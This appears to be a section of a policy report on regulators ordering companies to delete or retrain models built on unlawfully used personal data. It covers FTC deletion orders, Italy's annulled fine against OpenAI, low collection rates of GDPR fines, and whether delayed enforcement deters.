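The next order was against a company that was still in business, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to Clifford Chance's *FTC action results in a photo storage application deleting its facial recognition* (2021), Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to delete the models it had built from users' photos and the data derived from their faces. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company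 had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* reports. Chopra contrasted this with earlier cases in which the FTC had let companies keep their algorithms.

In 2022 the FTC made the weight-loss company WW delete algorithms built from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. WW also paid $1.5 million. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* quotes a news report from that time suggesting that such orders could become routine. Several more followed, including orders against the doorbell-camera company Ring and the antivirus company Avast. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. It had to stop using the technology in its stores for five years and delete its images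 and the models derived from them within 45 days.

The most recent deletion was an indirect result of enforcement. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in, although OkCupid's privacy policy ruled this out. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, in March 2026. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC didn't impose a fine because it had no power to do so for this type of violation.

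### Italy's fine against OpenAI

In Europe's best-known case about training a language model, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal ground, had been too vague in its privacy policy, hadn't checked users' ages, and hadn't reported a data breach. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, but didn't order it to delete or retrain a model.

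A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. The case depended on which country's authority had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority where it has its main office. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Garante opened formal proceedings on January 26, 2024, and Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on February 15.

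The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and it had already sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court disagreed. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that any unfinished case passes to the new lead authority, and found no legal basis for treating completed violations differently. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls this a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

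The ruling allows a foreign company under investigation to move its case to another EU country by opening an office there, even if the first authority has almost finished. The new authority may be willing to act, but it has to take over an investigation that another authority designed.

The table brings the cases together. "Lawfulness" means that the company lacked a valid legal ground, such as consent.

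| Case | Data | Main rule at issue | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTM v Sky Betting and Gaming, English courts, 2025 | Gambling behaviour | Lawfulness (consent) | Ruling on liability for the gambler | Court of Appeal reversed it in April 2026; Supreme Court appeal allowed in part |
| BetterHelp, FTC, 2023 | Mental health questionnaires, contact details | Deception and unfairness | $7.8 million, limits on sharing | Settled |
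| Healthline, California, 2025 | Titles of health articles people read | Purpose limitation, right to opt out | $1.55 million, limits on sharing | Settled |
| Replika, Italy, 2025 | Chats with a virtual companion | Lawfulness, transparency, minimization | €5 million, order to comply | Under appeal in May 2025; training inquiry opened |
| LinkedIn, Ireland, 2024 | Members' behaviour, inferred traits | Lawfulness, transparency, fairness | €310 million, reprimand, order to comply | Under appeal |
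| Xandr, Norway, October 2026 | Use of Grindr, advertising ID, IP address | Lawfulness, special categories | €8.6 million | Final decision by the authority |
| Openbank, Spain, November 2026 | Categories of spending | Lawfulness | €1.5 million, cut to €1.2 million | Paid |
| Uber, Netherlands, August 2026 | Drivers' ratings, suspected fraud | Automated decisions, information | About €825 million | Under appeal; practice stopped |
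| Cambridge Analytica, FTC, 2019 | Facebook Likes, personality scores | Deception | Delete data and algorithms | Company bankrupt |
| Everalbum, FTC, 2021 | Photos of faces | Deception | Delete data and models | Settled |
| WW/Kurbo, FTC, 2022 | Children's weight, food and exercise | Parental consent | $1.5 million, delete data and algorithms | Settled |
| Rite Aid, FTC, 2023 | Photos and videos of customers | Unfairness | Five-year ban, delete images and models | Settled |
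| OkCupid and Clarifai, FTC, 2026 | Dating photos, location | Deception | No fine; ban on misleading users | Clarifai says it deleted photos and models |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | Text used to train ChatGPT's models | Lawfulness, transparency, age checks | €15 million, information campaign | Annulled in March 2026 |

### Which rules did the work?

Only two of the 14 cases relied on purpose limitation or minimization. The Healthline case was about purpose limitation, and failure to minimize data was one of several violations in the Replika case. In most of the others, the company lacked valid consent or another legal ground, or misled people about what it was doing.

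These fourteen cases were chosen for their subject, so they don't show how authorities behave in general. Staab and colleagues note that violations of data minimization have led to penalties in the hundreds of millions. Ireland's fines against Instagram (€405 million) and TikTok (€345 million) both included breaches of the principle. But those cases were partly about settings that made children's accounts public by default. Those settings affected who could see the children's posts, and had little to do with what the companies' own systems could infer from them.

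The choice of rule matters because a company can often fix a lack of consent by asking again. LinkedIn could redesign its consent screen and keep analysing the users who agree. If the English Court of Appeal's view prevails, a bookmaker could likewise rely on a clearly worded consent box even when it knows that the person ticking it is a gambling addict. A finding that the company never needed the data would be harder to get around, because a customer's consent doesn't affect whether the data is necessary.

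Authorities probably prefer cases about consent and transparency because those violations are easier to prove. An inspector can read a privacy policy in an afternoon. To show that deposit times weren't necessary for a marketing model, the inspector would need the model, the data and an agreed definition of "necessary".

None of the 14 cases relied on the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, though an authority may have started an investigation without announcing it. Fines for breaking the ban became possible in August 2025. If an authority had opened a case that month and took as long as the LinkedIn inquiry, it would reach a decision in late 2031.

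### Has anyone checked that the models are gone?

Outsiders largely have to take a company's word that it has complied with a deletion order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the FTC's deletion orders depend on the company's own certification, sworn under penalty of perjury. Weights are quick to copy, and a copy that has been trained further can be hard to recognise as the same model. An agency that supervises a company for years might develop the ability to check, but a court that issues a single order may lack the access or expertise.

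Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models before deleting them, and The Next Web points out that nobody knows whether other models derived from them still exist. If a company has licensed a facial-recognition model to customers for years, there could be many models derived from it.

If a company keeps its model and promises only to remove some people's data from it, an auditor needs different evidence. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) separates several questions an auditor might ask. One is whether the current model still treats a person's record differently from data it never trained on. Another is whether the change from the old version to the new one reveals whose data the company tried to remove. Answering the second requires both versions, which a regulator may have but an ordinary user doesn't. A regulator that orders unlearning should therefore secure a copy of the old model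 first, because the company could otherwise destroy the main evidence of whether it complied.

None of these cases dealt with general psychological knowledge. No European authority ordered a model's deletion, and none of the American orders in the table concerned a general-purpose language model. Most of the deleted models recognised faces, so destroying them protected people from identification but didn't reduce anyone's knowledge of human weaknesses. The BetterHelp settlement didn't change Facebook's advertising system, and the European authorities that fined companies for profiling told them to change how they handled data from then on.

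US regulators may also be moving away from model deletion. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador called it one of "the more extreme measures" on the day of the OkCupid settlement, but added that all options remained open. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. In response, the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote customer reviews (DLA Piper, 2025). That order didn't concern training data, but companies under deletion orders have probably noticed that the FTC set it aside.

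### Six years to a decision

The slowest cases are about profiling. Ireland's regulator opened its inquiry into LinkedIn in August 2018 and decided it in October 2024. Norway took about six years over the complaint against Xandr, and the Netherlands took about as long over the part of a complaint against Uber about drivers losing their accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the same Uber complaint, from more than 170 French drivers, had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other violations.

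American authorities weren't always faster. The FTC began investigating OkCupid after a newspaper article in 2019 and settled in 2026, 12 years after OkCupid handed over the photos. Italy took about two years from first intervention to fine in both the Replika and ChatGPT cases, though the ChatGPT fine was later overturned.

Appeals add years to enforcement. Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision* describes a 2026 judgment that settled what kind of appeal LinkedIn could bring, whether it could challenge the fine and the violations in the same way (it can't), and whether it could introduce new evidence (it may be able to). The court had not yet ruled on the fine itself. A company that trained a model on unlawful data in 2018 would almost certainly have replaced it several times before a final judgment, possibly with models trained partly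 on the old one's outputs.

### Who has paid?

Ireland matters most here because so many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists every penalty it has imposed under the GDPR and what became of it. As of April 20, 2026, these were the totals:

| Status | Number of entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
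| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million |
| Awaiting court confirmation | 2 | €0.1 million |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had collected about 0.5% of the fines it had imposed. Most of that was a single €17 million payment by Meta. The rest came mainly from smaller organisations, such as a credit union that paid €5,000 and a charity that paid €1,500. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) found that the regulator had collected €125,000 of the more than €530 million in fines it imposed during 2025.

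Under Irish law, the regulator can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, or while an appeal is running. A company can therefore keep the money for years by appealing, even if it is unlikely to win. One of WhatsApp's fines, for €225 million, from August 2021, was still under appeal in April 2026.

The advisory firm Alliance Risk estimated in May 2026 that courts had annulled or companies were contesting €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines issued across Europe since 2018, or nearly 40%. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) gives the calculation, which counts only four fines under appeal, worth about €2.1 billion. The Irish list alone had €4 billion under appeal a month earlier, so the estimate is probably far too low, and the true share must be well over half.

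The European cases in the table are in an even worse state. The six fines total about €1.16 billion. LinkedIn and Uber are appealing theirs, and the court in Rome annulled OpenAI's. The appealed and annulled fines make up almost 99% of the total. Openbank has paid its fine, which makes up 0.1%.

### Does enforcement deter?

People who think enforcement works can point to changes that companies made without waiting for a fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is mostly critical of the regulators, gives several examples. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In June 2024, Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train language models on Europeans' public posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed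 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical safeguards such as removing identifying details. When the same regulator took X to court that August, X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

Some large fines have also survived appeal. In March 2026, France's highest administrative court upheld a €40 million penalty against the advertising company Criteo. That same month, Luxembourg's administrative court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine for targeted advertising because the regulator had never considered whether Amazon was negligent. But the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, and the regulator can try again.

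The opposing argument is about incentives. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that if a company caught with unlawful data only has to delete the files, the law encourages companies to use such data, because the model keeps what it learned. It calls for remedies that extend to the model, as in the Everalbum case. Critics can also point out that some authorities rarely punish anyone. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000, according to PPC Land.

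A rough calculation shows how much delay weakens a fine. Suppose a bookmaker earns an extra €10 million a year by timing bonuses to customers' losses. An authority takes six years to stop it and imposes a fine of €50 million. The fine falls due four years after that, with an even chance that a court annuls it first. If the bookmaker discounts future money by 8% a year, the fine costs it

0.5 × €50 million / 1.08¹⁰ ≈ €11.6 million

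in today's money, while six years of extra profit are worth about €46 million. The authority would have to raise the fine to about €200 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If it instead stopped the scheme after one year, the profit would be worth only €9.3 million, and the original fine would be enough even if the bookmaker still didn't have to pay it for ten years.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out legal costs, bad publicity and managers who want to obey the law, but they fit the record fairly well. The quickest changes came from bans, urgent court applications and pre-launch negotiations, when delay hurt the company. The largest fines came years after the conduct began, and companies have paid very little of them.

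When authorities intervened quickly, OpenAI and Meta mostly conceded better notices and more ways for individuals to keep their data out of training. These help the people who use them, but a model will still learn from everyone else's data that money worries make people hasty. Early intervention would work better against a bookmaker's system, because an authority could suspend the use of risk scores in marketing during its investigation, without first establishing what any model had learned.
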